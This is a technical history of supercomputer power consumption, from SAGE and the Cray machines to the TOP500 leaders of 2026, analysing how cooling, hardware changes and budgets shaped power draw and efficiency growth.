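The Cray-1, with its 115-kilowatt supply, was still in Stretch's power range. ASCI Red, ranked first in the world in 1997, drew about 850 kilowatts, which is within the range for an AN/FSQ-7 pair. ASCI White, ranked first in 2000, drew about 3 megawatts, clearly more than a pair. The largest machines therefore took 39 to 42 years to return to the power of an AN/FSQ-7 pair, counting from the opening of SAGE's first operational centre in 1958. They probably took a few years less to match a single AN/FSQ-7.

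Comparing unlike figures can distort this date. ASCI White's 3 megawatts match the figure that popular accounts give for SAGE, but ASCI White's cooling needed about another 3. Its facility power was therefore about twice that of a SAGE direction centre.

### Why power fell

The largest machines drew less power because energy per operation fell much faster than price per operation. The 709's prices help explain the difference. Its central processor cost $500,000, while its largest core memory, which stored each bit in a tiny magnetic ring, cost $940,000. A set of thirteen tape drives cost another $357,500. Replacing tubes with transistors removed the heaters from the whole machine but did little to make magnetic rings or tape drives cheaper. The tubes accounted for a much larger share of the machine's power than of its price, so the new hardware saved far more electricity than money.

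The change to transistors would not have reduced the power draw of the largest machines if buyers had raised their budgets enough. From the 709 to the 7090, the ratio e / a was 3.7, so a budget 3.7 times as large would have kept power level. Stretch is close to a test of this, because it cost 3 times as much as a 709 and drew about the same power, which implies a ratio of about 3. IBM lost money on Stretch at that price, so a price that covered its costs would have given a higher ratio. By these rough estimates, a buyer at the time had to spend three or four times as much to keep power level.

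A different explanation is that the AN/FSQ-7 was an outlier. SAGE, built to protect the country from nuclear attack, cost an estimated $8 billion to $12 billion in all. No scientific laboratory had that kind of money, so the next scientific machines were bound to be small by comparison. This explanation has considerable merit. Even without its standby computer, an AN/FSQ-7 drew about four times as much power as a typical 709, and with it, about eight times as much.

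The exceptional budget explains why the peak was so high, but power would probably have fallen within SAGE too. For the same task, the Air Force chose a planned successor, the AN/FSQ-32, that drew less power. Even a duplicated pair of AN/FSQ-32s would have drawn 213 to 407 kilowatts, at most a little over half of IBM's figure for the old pair.

It also mattered that early transistor machines could not be made faster by adding processors. Nobody yet had good ways of dividing one calculation among many processors. A laboratory with $10 million could have bought three 7090s, but they would have been three separate computers. Lockheed's Sunnyvale site had done something similar in the tube era, with two 709s.

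Making a single processor physically larger didn't help either, because signals take time to travel. The CDC 6600 ran at ten million cycles a second, and in one cycle a signal covers only about 20 metres of wire. Cray packed the circuits tightly to keep the wires short and used refrigerant to remove the heat. A buyer could therefore usefully put only so much money, and with it power, into one machine.

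The timing of the return to high power fits this explanation. ASCI Red had more than 9,000 processors working together. Once builders could join that many processors, a larger budget could buy a faster machine almost without limit, and power rose with it. But budgets also grew in the 1990s, so the timing alone can't show how much of the rise came from joining more processors and how much from having more money.

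### Premise 2 with and without SAGE

Premise 2 holds in the weak sense either way. All the large transistor machines needed a room with dedicated power and cooling, and the AN/FSQ-32 would have filled much of a floor. Even the 7090, at perhaps 30 kilowatts, needed its own air-conditioned room, though its electricity use would not have revealed its presence.

In the strong sense, premise 2 clearly fails at this change of hardware if the AN/FSQ-7 qualifies as a leadership supercomputer. It was among the most powerful computers of its day, but IBM built it for one task rather than for general use. Power fell by a factor of 7 to 10 from the AN/FSQ-7 pair to Stretch, or by about 4 to 5 counting only the pair's active computer.

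If SAGE is left out, ENIAC drew 150 kilowatts, and the 709 and Stretch each drew about 100. Power was roughly level across these machines, so premise 2 comes close to holding even in the strong sense. Power stayed level only because Los Alamos wanted a machine in a much higher price class than the 709. Three years after Stretch, the CDC 6600 was faster and, judging by its main cabinet, drew considerably less power.

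## Custom vector machines and the microprocessors that replaced them

From the mid-1970s until the early 1990s, most of the fastest computers were vector machines, with one or a few custom processors in a compact cabinet. Like the designers of the CDC 6600, their designers had to make a processor smaller to make it faster, and a smaller processor was harder to cool. With microprocessors, builders could instead gain speed by adding cabinets.

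### One instruction for a whole list

To add two lists of 64 numbers, an ordinary processor runs a loop 64 times. Each time, it fetches a number from each list, adds them, stores the sum and checks whether the list has ended. A vector processor can add the lists with a single instruction, and its adder works like an assembly line. In the Cray-1, introduced in 1976, an addition went through six stages, each taking one clock cycle of 12.5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and a new pair of numbers could enter on every cycle. The first sum came out after 6 cycles and the other 63 followed at one per cycle. The list therefore took about 69 cycles, compared with 384 for an adder that finished each sum before starting the next.

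The Cray-1 could also pass results directly from one assembly line to another. If a program multiplied two lists and then added a third, the adder started as soon as the first product appeared. With one multiplication and one addition per cycle, the machine ran at 160 megaflop/s, usually given as its maximum speed.

This works only if the sums are independent. If each sum needs the previous one, the next pair has to wait and the assembly line runs nearly empty. Programmers and compilers therefore had to arrange as much of each calculation as possible into regular lists. Earlier vector machines needed lists of about a hundred numbers to compete with ordinary processing, while the Cray-1 needed only two to four.

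### Short wires and hot gates

A signal crosses a circuit board at about 17 centimetres per nanosecond, so in one Cray-1 cycle it could travel about two metres if it passed through no logic gates. Kolodzey (1981), in *CRAY-1 Computer Technology*, explains that the designers divided each cycle into eight steps of about 1.5 nanoseconds. In each step, a signal spent about half the time in one logic gate and half in wiring. No wire between circuit modules could be longer than four feet (1.2 metres).

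Seymour Cray therefore built the machine in the shape of a C. Twelve columns of circuits, each about two metres high, formed three quarters of a circle less than 1.5 metres across. Signals also had to arrive at the right moment, so between 10 and 20 percent of the chip packages served only to lengthen paths that were too short.

The chips used bipolar transistors in a type of circuit called emitter-coupled logic. Each gate steers a steady current down one of two paths and never shuts it off. This makes switching very fast, but the gate draws as much power when idle as when busy, much as a vacuum tube's heater does. A gate in the Cray-1 had a delay of 0.75 nanoseconds and gave off 60 milliwatts. Kolodzey notes that for a given circuit technology the product of power and delay is limited:

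gate power × gate delay ≈ constant

For the Cray-1's gates, the product is 45 trillionths of a joule. Halving the delay with the same technology would double the power.

Short wires and fast gates together make cooling much harder. Suppose a designer keeps the same circuits and the same number of gates but wants the clock to run s times as fast. Gate delays must fall by a factor of s, which raises the power by s. Wires must also become s times shorter, which cuts the machine's surface area by s². The heat leaving each unit of surface then rises by

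s × s² = s³

so doubling the clock speed means removing eight times as much heat through each square centimetre. Better circuits lower the product of power and delay and so soften the rule, but designers generally used much of that gain to make the clock faster still.

Most of the heat came from outside the processor. Kolodzey gives figures for the Cray-1S, a version announced in 1979 with up to four times the memory. Its processor had 230,000 gates and gave off 14.4 kilowatts, while a full memory gave off 81 kilowatts. Losses in the power supplies brought the total to about 130 kilowatts. The memory also used fast bipolar chips, and it had to be within a few feet of the processor.

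The Cray-1 produced about four times as much heat per cubic inch as its predecessor, the CDC 7600. Copper plates between the circuit boards carried the heat to aluminium bars in the columns, and a refrigerant flowed through steel tubes inside the bars. A small Minnesota company needed a year and a half of trial and error to make the first good bar. Cast aluminium is porous, so refrigerant could leak through it and the oil in the refrigerant could settle on the circuits.

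### From refrigerant to immersion

Cray Research, which Seymour Cray had founded, next put several processors in one machine. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Cray Technology*, the four-processor X-MP took up the same space as a Cray-1 because its chips were faster and denser.

The Cray-2 of 1985 had a cycle of 4.1 nanoseconds, a third of the Cray-1's, and a cabinet only about four feet high. Under the cube rule, a Cray-2 built with the Cray-1's circuits would have had to shed nearly thirty times as much heat per unit of surface. Newer chips reduced that figure, but cold metal bars still could not remove enough heat. The designers therefore submerged dense stacks of circuit boards in Fluorinert, a liquid that does not conduct electricity, and cooled the liquid in a separate tank. The Computer History Museum's *Cray-2 CPU and cooling tower* lists a price of $12 million to $20 million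 and a speed of 488 megaflop/s per processor. The machine drew about 200 kilowatts.

Cray Research was still cooling its largest machines with liquid a decade later. In the T90 of 1995, its last bipolar vector machine, a non-conducting liquid carried heat from the circuit modules and power supplies to water, as Cray Research's *Heat Exchanger Unit HEU T90 Power Cooling and Control System* (1995) describes. The T90 had up to 32 processors, compared with four in the X-MP of 1984. The number grew slowly because all the processors shared one memory and each needed a short, fast path to every part of it, so a customer with more money could not order a machine ten times as large.

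### CMOS and the drop in heat

Microprocessors used a different kind of circuit, complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor (CMOS), which pairs transistors so that one of each pair is always off and almost no current flows except while a gate is switching. CMOS ran far cooler than bipolar logic but was much slower for most of the 1980s. The American company ETA Systems built its ETA-10 supercomputer from CMOS chips in 1987 and had to cool the processors with liquid nitrogen to make them fast enough. CMOS caught up because its transistors got faster as manufacturers shrank them, and because a whole processor could fit on one chip, where the wires between its parts could be very short.

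*Review of cooling technologies for computer products* (Chu, Simons and colleagues at IBM, 2004) includes a well-known curve of the heat given off per unit area by the modules that hold the chips in large computers. The heat rose slowly through the 1960s and 1970s, then steeply in the 1980s, and bipolar modules peaked at a little over ten watts per square centimetre around 1990. The first CMOS modules, in the mid-1990s, gave off only a fraction of that. CMOS modules reached the same level by about 2004, roughly ten years after the first CMOS mainframes and nearly fifteen after the bipolar peak.

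Cooling engineers noticed early that heat was becoming a problem again. Electronics Cooling's *Computer Related Thermal Packaging at the Millenial Divide* (2000) described the relief from high heat as a "short-lived hiatus". *High Powered Chip Cooling* (2005), in the same magazine, reported that CMOS had let computers return to air cooling in the 1990s but that heat per unit area was again rising sharply. Manufacturers had put more transistors on each chip and switched them more often.

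The curve covers mostly mainframes, and it measures how concentrated the heat is rather than a machine's total heat. In the 1990s, the heat in modules became less concentrated, while the power of the largest supercomputers rose from hundreds of kilowatts to megawatts.

### The killer micros

In October 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, wrote on the discussion network Usenet that the best microprocessors already ran ordinary, non-vector code faster than supercomputers did. Brooks expected them to be faster on vector code too within a few years. Supercomputers would then consist of hundreds or thousands of mass-produced microprocessors, with custom electronics only for the network between them and some error correction. Brooks expected cooling to remain a problem, because so many sources of heat would be packed together.

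In *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, the physical oceanographer John McCalpin (1989) accepted the point about ordinary code but thought it largely irrelevant, because people bought supercomputers for long calculations that suited vector machines. Some of his own programs ran more than 100 times as fast on an ETA-10 as on a microprocessor workstation. A small vector workstation narrowed the gap to a factor of 20. At that ratio, a researcher who got less than 1.2 hours a day on the shared supercomputer would finish sooner on the workstation, which could run 24 hours a day.

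McCalpin's stronger objection was about memory. To add two lists at full speed, a vector processor must read two 8-byte numbers and write one every cycle, a total of 24 bytes. Ordinary programs rarely need that much memory traffic, so the makers of mass-market chips had little reason to pay for it. McCalpin was largely right about this. Microprocessors gained short vector instructions in the late 1990s, but their memory bandwidth has lagged behind their arithmetic speed ever since.

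Brooks was right about which machines would win, and they won mainly because their processors sold in much larger numbers. If a new processor costs $100 million to design, a company that sells a thousand of them in supercomputers has to recover $100,000 on each one. A company that sells ten million in personal computers has to recover only $10 on each, and can also afford to start on a better design sooner. The programmer Eric Raymond made the same argument in the Usenet thread, saying that development money goes to the processors that sell in volume, so those eventually become the fast ones.

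### Thousands of processors that exchange messages

Builders still had to make many slow processors do the work of one fast one. They usually did this with message passing, in which each processor, or small group of processors, has its own memory, and a program explicitly sends data from one to another. No processor needs a short wire to a common memory, so the machine can spread across a room.

In a weather model, for example, the programmer cuts the atmosphere into blocks and gives one to each processor. At every time step, a processor updates its own block, then sends the values on the block's faces to its neighbours. For a block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, it computes a million cells and sends about 60,000, or 6 percent. If the same model runs on a thousand times as many processors, each block has only 10 × 10 × 10 cells, and the processor computes 1,000 cells and sends about 600, or 60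 percent. Communication then takes a much larger share of the time, unless the user also makes the model larger.

Clusters of ordinary PCs could run such programs too. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center connected 16 PC processors with standard office networking and ran the free Linux operating system on them. They called the machine Beowulf, a name that came to mean any cluster of this kind. By 1997 a Beowulf with 16 of Intel's Pentium Pro processors cost about $50,000 and could sustain about a gigaflop/s on an astrophysics program. That was about half the Cray-2's peak speed, for well under a hundredth of its price.

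ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, used the same processors in far greater numbers. The United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons and wanted to simulate them instead. Mattson and Henry, in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, describe a five-year, $900 million programme that began in 1995 and aimed to produce a 100 teraflop/s machine early in the next century. ASCI Red, the programme's first machine, had 9,216 Pentium Pros, which ran at 200 megahertz and passed messages across a grid of custom network chips. With three quarters of its processors installed, it passed one teraflop/s on LINPACK in December 1996. The full machine reached 1.34 teraflop/s in 1997, against a theoretical peak of 1.8.

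Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) put the original agreement at $46 million. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time* puts the price of the finished machine at $55 million, or about $6,000 per processor, including its share of memory, network and disks. In Intel's *One Trillion-Operations-Per-Second!* (1996), a company vice-president said the design let the government use "the R&D muscle of the marketplace". Intel still found the business unattractive, and had already closed its supercomputer division by the time the machine was running.

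Vector machines made up about two thirds of the TOP500 list in June 1993, and microprocessor machines about a quarter. By the end of the decade, vector machines had fallen to roughly a tenth of the list, and nearly all the rest used microprocessors.

The change was less orderly among the very fastest machines. In a table of the LINPACK records of the 1990s, Mattson and Henry credit every record to a machine with off-the-shelf microprocessors. But the CM-5 also had custom vector units. Hitachi had modified the processors of the CP-PACS, the record holder before ASCI Red, so that they could stream data from memory somewhat like a vector machine. The table also omits Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel, a Fujitsu vector machine that ranked first on four TOP500 lists between 1993 and 1995. It had 140 processors, each with its own memory, so it too could grow by adding cabinets.

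### What limited a machine made of cabinets

ASCI Red's power peaked at 850 kilowatts, according to Tech Monitor, more than seven times the rating of the Cray-1's supply. It was still easier to cool, because it spread its heat over 85 cabinets at about 10 kilowatts each, and a fan unit on top of each cabinet was enough. Tech Monitor says the machine also needed 300 tons of air-conditioning equipment. This probably refers to cooling capacity, not weight, since 300 tons of refrigeration can remove just over a megawatt of heat. If Sandia had wanted twice the speed, Intel could have supplied another 85 cabinets with the same fans, because the heat of a single processor or cabinet no longer limited the size of the whole machine.

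Money and electricity were now the obvious limits. Reliability was another, because more parts meant more frequent failures, as with ENIAC's tubes. Intel wanted programs to run for more than 50 hours on average before a fault stopped them. To meet that target, each processor and its share of the hardware could cause such a fault only once in about 53 years. Technicians could replace most parts while the machine ran, and long programs were to save their state regularly so that they could restart.

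Programs also had to run well in parallel. Amdahl's law gives the limit: if a fraction f of the work has to run on one processor, N processors make the program faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / N)

If 1 percent of a program's work cannot be done in parallel, 1,000 processors run the program 91 times as fast as one processor, 9,000 run it 99 times as fast, and no number of processors can run it 100 times as fast.

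In 1988, researchers at Sandia showed that a machine like ASCI Red could be worth buying despite this law, which had led many computer designers in the 1980s to think otherwise. They obtained speedups of more than 1,000 on a machine with 1,024 processors by making the problem larger as they added processors. A finer grid adds a lot of parallel work but little serial work, so f falls. This suited the weapons laboratories, which wanted finer grids anyway. It also gave them a reason to use any improvement in hardware for a larger calculation, as premise 3 supposes, because they would have gained much less by running the same calculation faster.

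Even so, a single program did not always use all of ASCI Red. Sandia's 54-million-cell simulation of a comet hitting the ocean ran for 48 hours on 1,500 processors, about a sixth of the machine. Part of the case for a large machine was that many people could share it, but several smaller machines could have met that need.

The power formula shows how this change of hardware differed from the earlier change to transistors. ASCI Red's peak speed was about 920 times that of a four-processor Cray-2. It drew a little over four times as much power and cost roughly three to five times as much. The terms, without adjusting for inflation, are:

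- budget: g = 2.8 to 4.6
- speed per dollar: a = 200 to 340
- speed per watt: e = about 220

Speed per dollar and speed per watt improved by similar amounts from the Cray-2 to ASCI Red, so a machine bought with an unchanged budget would have drawn roughly the same power. Most of the increase in power use therefore came from the larger budget. From the 709 to the 7090, by contrast, speed per watt improved nearly four times as much as speed per dollar. Twelve years and several generations of chips separate the Cray-2 from ASCI Red, which makes this comparison less clean than the one between the two IBM machines. Adjusting for inflation would also attribute more of the rise in power use to the hardware and less to the budget.

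Mass production is a likely reason for the difference. Transistors had done little to make memory cheaper, but microprocessors and the memory chips sold with them were cheap because millions of other customers shared their development costs. Price therefore fell about as fast as energy per operation.

### Japan's Earth Simulator

In June 2002 a vector machine took first place again. The Earth Simulator in Yokohama, which NEC built for climate and earthquake research, scored 35.86 teraflop/s on LINPACK. That was almost five times the score of the previous leader, IBM's ASCI White, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*. The Earth Simulator stayed first for five lists in a row.

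NEC's Earth Simulator had little in common with the Cray-2 beyond its vector instructions. NEC had given up bipolar circuits and the single cabinet. Watanabe and Otsuka, in *The Whole Earth Simulator*, describe 640 nodes, each with eight processors that shared a memory. Each processor was a single CMOS chip that used about 140 watts. The nodes exchanged messages over a central network, and air from beneath a raised floor cooled the cabinets.

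The Earth Simulator had also kept the memory bandwidth that McCalpin thought mass-market chips would lack. Each of its processors could move 4 bytes to or from memory for every operation at peak speed, compared with 1.3 bytes for a node of ASCI Red. A simulation of the global atmosphere ran at 66.5 percent of the machine's peak, and two fluid simulations ran at about 40 percent. Microprocessor machines of the time often managed less than 10 percent on programs of this kind, so LINPACK probably understated the Earth Simulator's lead on the work it was built for.

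The Earth Simulator was expensive. CBS News' *Supercomputer Shatters Speed Mark* reported that the Japanese government had spent $350 million to $400 million over five years. TOP500 gives the project's cost as 60 billion yen, which was closer to $500 million at the time, but that figure may cover more than the computer. In 2003 Virginia Tech joined 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a cluster that scored 10.3 teraflop/s and took third place, with hardware that cost about $5 million. The Earth Simulator cost about twenty times as much per unit of LINPACK speed.

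Published figures for the Earth Simulator's power consumption differ by a factor of four. Its TOP500 entry lists 3.2 megawatts. TOP500's history page gives 20 kilowatts for each two-node cabinet, or 6.4 megawatts for 320 cabinets. Imperial College London's *Advanced Computer Architecture Chapter 7.6* (2003) gives 20 kilovolt-amperes for each node, or nearly 13 megavolt-amperes in total, and many later accounts give 12 megawatts.

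The component figures in Watanabe and Otsuka's slides suggest that the lowest number is right. The 5,120 processors would have used 0.7 megawatts, and the memory units, at 60 watts each, another 1.2. The network, other circuits and power supply losses could plausibly bring the total to 3.2 megawatts, but are very unlikely to bring it to 12. The figure of 20 kilowatts per cabinet may be the capacity of the cabinet's power supply. The 12 megawatts could come from confusing nodes with cabinets, or could be an estimate for the whole facility. A common rule of the time allowed 0.7 watts of cooling for each watt of computing, which would raise the total from 6.4 megawatts to about 11.

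If the 3.2-megawatt figure is right, the Earth Simulator drew about the same power as ASCI White and was five times as fast. ASCI White cost roughly $110 million and the Earth Simulator at least three times as much, so the Earth Simulator drew only about a third as many watts per dollar. Custom chips are expensive to design and to make in small numbers, and that spending does not increase the power they draw. For a given budget, switching from custom to mass-produced hardware therefore tends to increase the power a machine draws.

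The table shows how the heat spread out as machines grew. The cabinet counts leave out disks and cooling equipment where the sources list them separately.

| Machine | Year | Processors | Cabinets | Machine power | Power per cabinet | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 1 | 1 | 115 kW | 115 kW | refrigerant in metal bars |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | 4 | 1 | about 200 kW | about 200 kW | immersion in liquid |
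| ASCI Red | 1997 | 9,216 | 85 | 850 kW | 10 kW | air |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 5,120 | 385 | 3,200 kW | about 8 kW | air |

The Earth Simulator is a counterexample to Brooks's prediction, but its size can be explained in the same way as ASCI Red's. Both machines consisted of many similar cabinets, and the buyer's budget did more than the type of processor to determine how many. Few buyers followed Japan's example. By November 2004, when an IBM machine with thousands of small, low-power processors took first place, only 21 vector machines remained on the list, Tech Monitor reported. The Earth Simulator alone accounted for more than half of their combined speed.

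## Power of the top-ranked machine from the Cray-1 to 2026

Between 1976 and 2026, the speed of the world's leading computer rose about 14-billion-fold, while its power rose about 370-fold and its energy efficiency about 37-million-fold. How much of the speedup came from efficiency and how much from power varied a lot from one period to the next, and several new leaders drew less power than the machines they replaced.

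### The leading machines in one table

No ranking existed before 1993, so for earlier years the table uses the Cray-1 and the Cray-2. Each was the fastest general-purpose computer of its day and has a usable power figure. Their speeds are theoretical peaks, because LINPACK scores of that time came from very small problems. All the other machines ranked first on the TOP500, and their speeds are LINPACK scores.

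The year given for each machine is when it appeared or first took the lead. Many leaders were later expanded, so each machine's speed and power come from the same list where possible, even if that list is from a later year. The figures for BlueGene/L, an IBM machine at Lawrence Livermore, come from TOP500's *June 2008* (2008), when it had just lost first place. Five former or then-current leaders were in the top ten of TOP500 (2013), and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) and *June 2026* (2026) cover most of the newest. Speeds for Jaguar, TaihuLight and Summit come from R&D World and *Fastest supercomputer by year*.

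| Machine | Year | Hardware | Speed | Power (MW) | Megaflop/s per watt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | 1976 | custom vector | 160 megaflop/s (peak) | 0.115 | 0.0014 | Longbottom |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | custom vector | 1.95 gigaflop/s (peak) | about 0.2 | 0.01 | Computer History Museum (speed) |
| CM-5 | 1993 | microprocessors, vector units | 59.7 gigaflop/s | not listed | | TOP500 |
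| Numerical Wind Tunnel | 1993 | custom vector | 229 gigaflop/s | 0.50 | 0.46 | TOP500 |
| CP-PACS | 1996 | modified microprocessors | 368 gigaflop/s | not listed | | TOP500 |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | microprocessors | 1.34 teraflop/s | 0.85 | 1.6 | TOP500 (speed), Tech Monitor (power) |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | custom vector | 35.9 teraflop/s | 3.20 | 11 | TOP500 |
| BlueGene/L | 2004 | low-power microprocessors | 478 teraflop/s | 2.33 | 205 | TOP500 |
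| Roadrunner | 2008 | processors and accelerators | 1.03 petaflop/s | 2.35 | 438 | TOP500 |
| Jaguar | 2009 | microprocessors | 1.76 petaflop/s | 6.95 | 253 | R&D World (speed), TOP500 (power) |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | processors and accelerators | 2.57 petaflop/s | 4.04 | 635 | TOP500 |
| K computer | 2011 | microprocessors | 10.5 petaflop/s | 12.66 | 830 | TOP500 |
| Sequoia | 2012 | low-power microprocessors | 17.2 petaflop/s | 7.89 | 2,180 | TOP500 |
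| Titan | 2012 | processors and accelerators | 17.6 petaflop/s | 8.21 | 2,140 | TOP500 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | processors and accelerators | 33.9 petaflop/s | 17.81 | 1,900 | TOP500 |
| TaihuLight | 2016 | custom processors | 93.0 petaflop/s | 15.37 | 6,050 | *Fastest supercomputer by year* (speed), TOP500 (power) |
| Summit | 2018 | processors and accelerators | 149 petaflop/s | 10.10 | 14,700 | *Fastest supercomputer by year* (speed), TOP500 (power) |
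| Fugaku | 2020 | custom processors | 442 petaflop/s | 29.90 | 14,800 | TOP500 |
| Frontier | 2022 | processors and accelerators | 1.19 exaflop/s | 22.70 | 52,600 | Benhari and colleagues |
| El Capitan | 2024 | processors and accelerators | 1.81 exaflop/s | 29.69 | 60,900 | TOP500 |
| LineShine | 2026 | custom processors | 2.20 exaflop/s | 42.22 | 52,100 | TOP500 |

The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, so LineShine's row is current. The table leaves out three top-ranked machines. Intel's Paragon XP/S140 and Hitachi's SR2201 have no power entry, and ASCI White drew about 3 megawatts.

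The early power figures are the least reliable. The TOP500 first published energy efficiency in June 2008, so the few power figures on older lists probably come from manufacturers' specifications or were added later. Among the top five machines of November 1996, only the Numerical Wind Tunnel has a power figure. Round numbers, such as the Earth Simulator's 3,200 kilowatts, look more like rated power than measured power. A twofold error in an early row would matter little against a 370-fold rise, but it could reverse a comparison between neighbouring rows.

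The recent end of the series has gaps too. In list data from Meuer and colleagues for June 2026, five of the first twenty machines have no power figure, including Microsoft's Eagle at No. 7. The efficiency ranking in TOP500 (2026) places machines without a power figure last, and they fill every place from No. 401 down, so at least a fifth of the list has none. Every top-ranked machine since the Earth Simulator has a figure, but owners report their own numbers, and according to Benhari and colleagues almost nobody checks them independently.

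### What the power figure covers

Measuring a machine's average power during a LINPACK run takes several sets of meters. *First Experiences With Validating and Using the Cray Power Management Database Tool* (Fourestey, Cumming and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre measured its machine Piz Daint. The computing cabinets, their cooling fans and the file system had separate electrical supplies, each with its own meters. The fans shared a supply with the pumps for the cooling water, so staff fixed the pumps at 16 kilowatts and subtracted that amount. The building's meters gave a total of 1,635 kilowatts, while sensors inside the computing nodes, corrected for the fans and the network, gave 1,526. The sensors' figure was 7 percent lower partly because it left out disks and the service computers that run the system.

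Owners can also partly control the result. For its energy-efficiency entry, the Swiss centre slowed the ordinary processors from 2.6 to 1.9 gigahertz and ran all the matrix multiplication on the accelerators. Earlier entries varied even more. Fourestey and colleagues say that the first measurement methods were poorly defined and hard to reproduce until a working group published a detailed procedure. Even then, the procedure's least strict level at first let an owner measure the power of one sixty-fourth of a machine and multiply to estimate the total.

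LINPACK keeps the arithmetic units busier than most scientific programs do. On Piz Daint, the fans went above 80 percent of full speed only during LINPACK runs for the TOP500, so the listed power is probably higher than a machine's average in ordinary use. The listed power is still well below peak facility power, which also covers the chillers and pumps. Pilz and colleagues give facility figures of 13 megawatts for Summit and 24 for Tianhe-2, about 30 and 35 percent above the values in the table. At those ratios, LineShine's site would need 54 to 57 megawatts. The average ratios for AI clusters would give about 70, and LineShine's true figure could lie anywhere between these estimates.

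Making a machine larger slightly lowers its efficiency, as TOP500 (2024) notes. KAIROS, which leads the efficiency ranking, and JUPITER, the German machine in fifth place overall, use the same design and the same Nvidia chips. JUPITER is about 330 times as fast and 14 percent less efficient. A top-ranked machine therefore uses a lot of power mainly because it is large, and only slightly because joining so many parts together lowers its efficiency.

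### Growth rates

Logarithms make it possible to split the growth in speed between efficiency and power:

share from efficiency = ln(efficiency factor) / ln(speed factor)

The table gives yearly growth factors for the whole span and for four periods.

| Period | Years | Speed | Efficiency | Power | Share from efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 to ASCI Red | 1976–1997 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 78% |
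| ASCI Red to Roadrunner | 1997–2008 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 85% |
| Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 | 2008–2013 | 2.01 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 42% |
| Tianhe-2 to LineShine | 2013–2026 | 1.38 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 79% |
| Whole span | 1976–2026 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.12 | 75% |

The Cray-1's peak speed is a high starting point, which lowers the calculated growth rate. If we started from its LINPACK score of 14 megaflop/s instead, speed would have grown 1.67-fold a year over the whole span. All of the extra growth would count as efficiency, because the power figures would not change.

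Power grew by only 7 to 10 percent a year in three of the four periods, but by half every year from 2008 to 2013. According to TOP500's highlights for June 2014, the speed of the machines at the bottom of the list had grown by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and by only 55 percent a year since. But the top-ranked machines kept doubling their speed every year until 2013, largely by drawing more power. Efficiency was improving more slowly during this time because chips could shed only so much heat.

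### Why published growth rates differ

Pilz and colleagues give a much lower growth rate for the top machine, 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023. They converted it from a report by Benhari and colleagues that LINPACK scores doubled every 1.87 years on average. The conversion is right, since 2^(1/1.87) = 1.45, but the top machine's score grew considerably faster.

The CM-5, the first machine to lead the TOP500 list, scored 59.7 gigaflop/s in June 1993, according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*. If the leader's speed had then doubled every 1.87 years, it would have reached about 4 petaflop/s in 2023. Frontier, the leader that year, scored 1,194 petaflop/s, about 300 times as much. A 4-petaflop/s machine would be in the lower half of the June 2026 list, where No. 373 scored 3.64 petaflop/s. The leader's speed grew 1.75-fold a year from the CM-5 to Frontier, and about 1.7-fold a year from the CM-5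 to LineShine, doubling roughly every 16 months.

Benhari and colleagues plot both the leader and the average of all 500 machines, and do not clearly say which one doubles every 1.87 years. Their table of growth over three four-year periods suggests that it is the average. The leader grew by factors of 13.20, 4.24 and 7.68, which multiply to 430 between 2010 and 2022, or 1.66-fold a year. The same calculation for all 500 machines gives 1.48-fold a year, much closer to the 1.45-fold implied by doubling every 1.87 years.

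The choice of years may also matter. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025) find in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* that the list's growth slowed in 2013 and has since fitted Moore's law, which they take to mean a doubling every two years. The top machine slowed at about the same time, with its speed growing 1.94-fold a year from 1993 to 2013 but only 1.43-fold a year from Tianhe-2 in 2013 to Frontier in 2023. A rate of 1.45 is therefore about right for the top machine from 2013 to 2023 but far too low for the whole period from 1993 to 2023.

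The correction makes little difference to Pilz and colleagues' comparison. The computing performance of the TOP500 leader grew about 1.5-fold a year between 2019 (Summit) and 2025 (El Capitan), still far below the 2.5-fold a year of the leading AI supercomputers.

### Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 to LineShine

Roadrunner ran at 1,026 teraflop/s on 2.345 megawatts, and Tianhe-2 at 33,863 teraflop/s on 17.808. Dividing the later machine's figures by the earlier one's gives

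33 (speed) = 4.35 (efficiency) × 7.6 (power)

So within five years the power of the leading machine rose far more than its efficiency. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, thirteen years later, the proportions are the other way round:

65 (speed) = 27 (efficiency) × 2.4 (power)

At Tianhe-2's efficiency, LineShine would draw about 1.16 gigawatts. In the early 2010s, Fourestey and colleagues wrote that, if the trend from Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 continued, the first exascale machine would need more than 100 megawatts. That machine, Frontier, needed a little over 20 megawatts.

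The first decomposition depends heavily on its starting point. TOP500's *November 2008* (2008) points out that Roadrunner was unusually efficient for its time. The average top-ten machine that month drew 2.48 megawatts, about as much as Roadrunner, but delivered only 228 megaflop/s per watt, roughly half of Roadrunner's efficiency. Jaguar, which took the lead in November 2009, was closer to the average efficiency. From Jaguar to Tianhe-2, speed grew by a factor of 19, efficiency by 7.5 and power by 2.6, so efficiency again accounts for most of the growth. Power did grow faster than efficiency between Roadrunner and Tianhe-2, but that comparison is not a good measure of how slowly chips were improving around 2010.

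Nearly all of the 27-fold gain in efficiency in the second decomposition came before 2023. LineShine is 1.84 times as fast as Frontier was in that year and draws 1.86 times as much power, so it is slightly less efficient. LineShine has no accelerators, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so it is a poor guide to the best hardware available. But the most efficient machines have also improved slowly, from 65 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2023 to 73 in June 2026.

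### When a new leader drew less power

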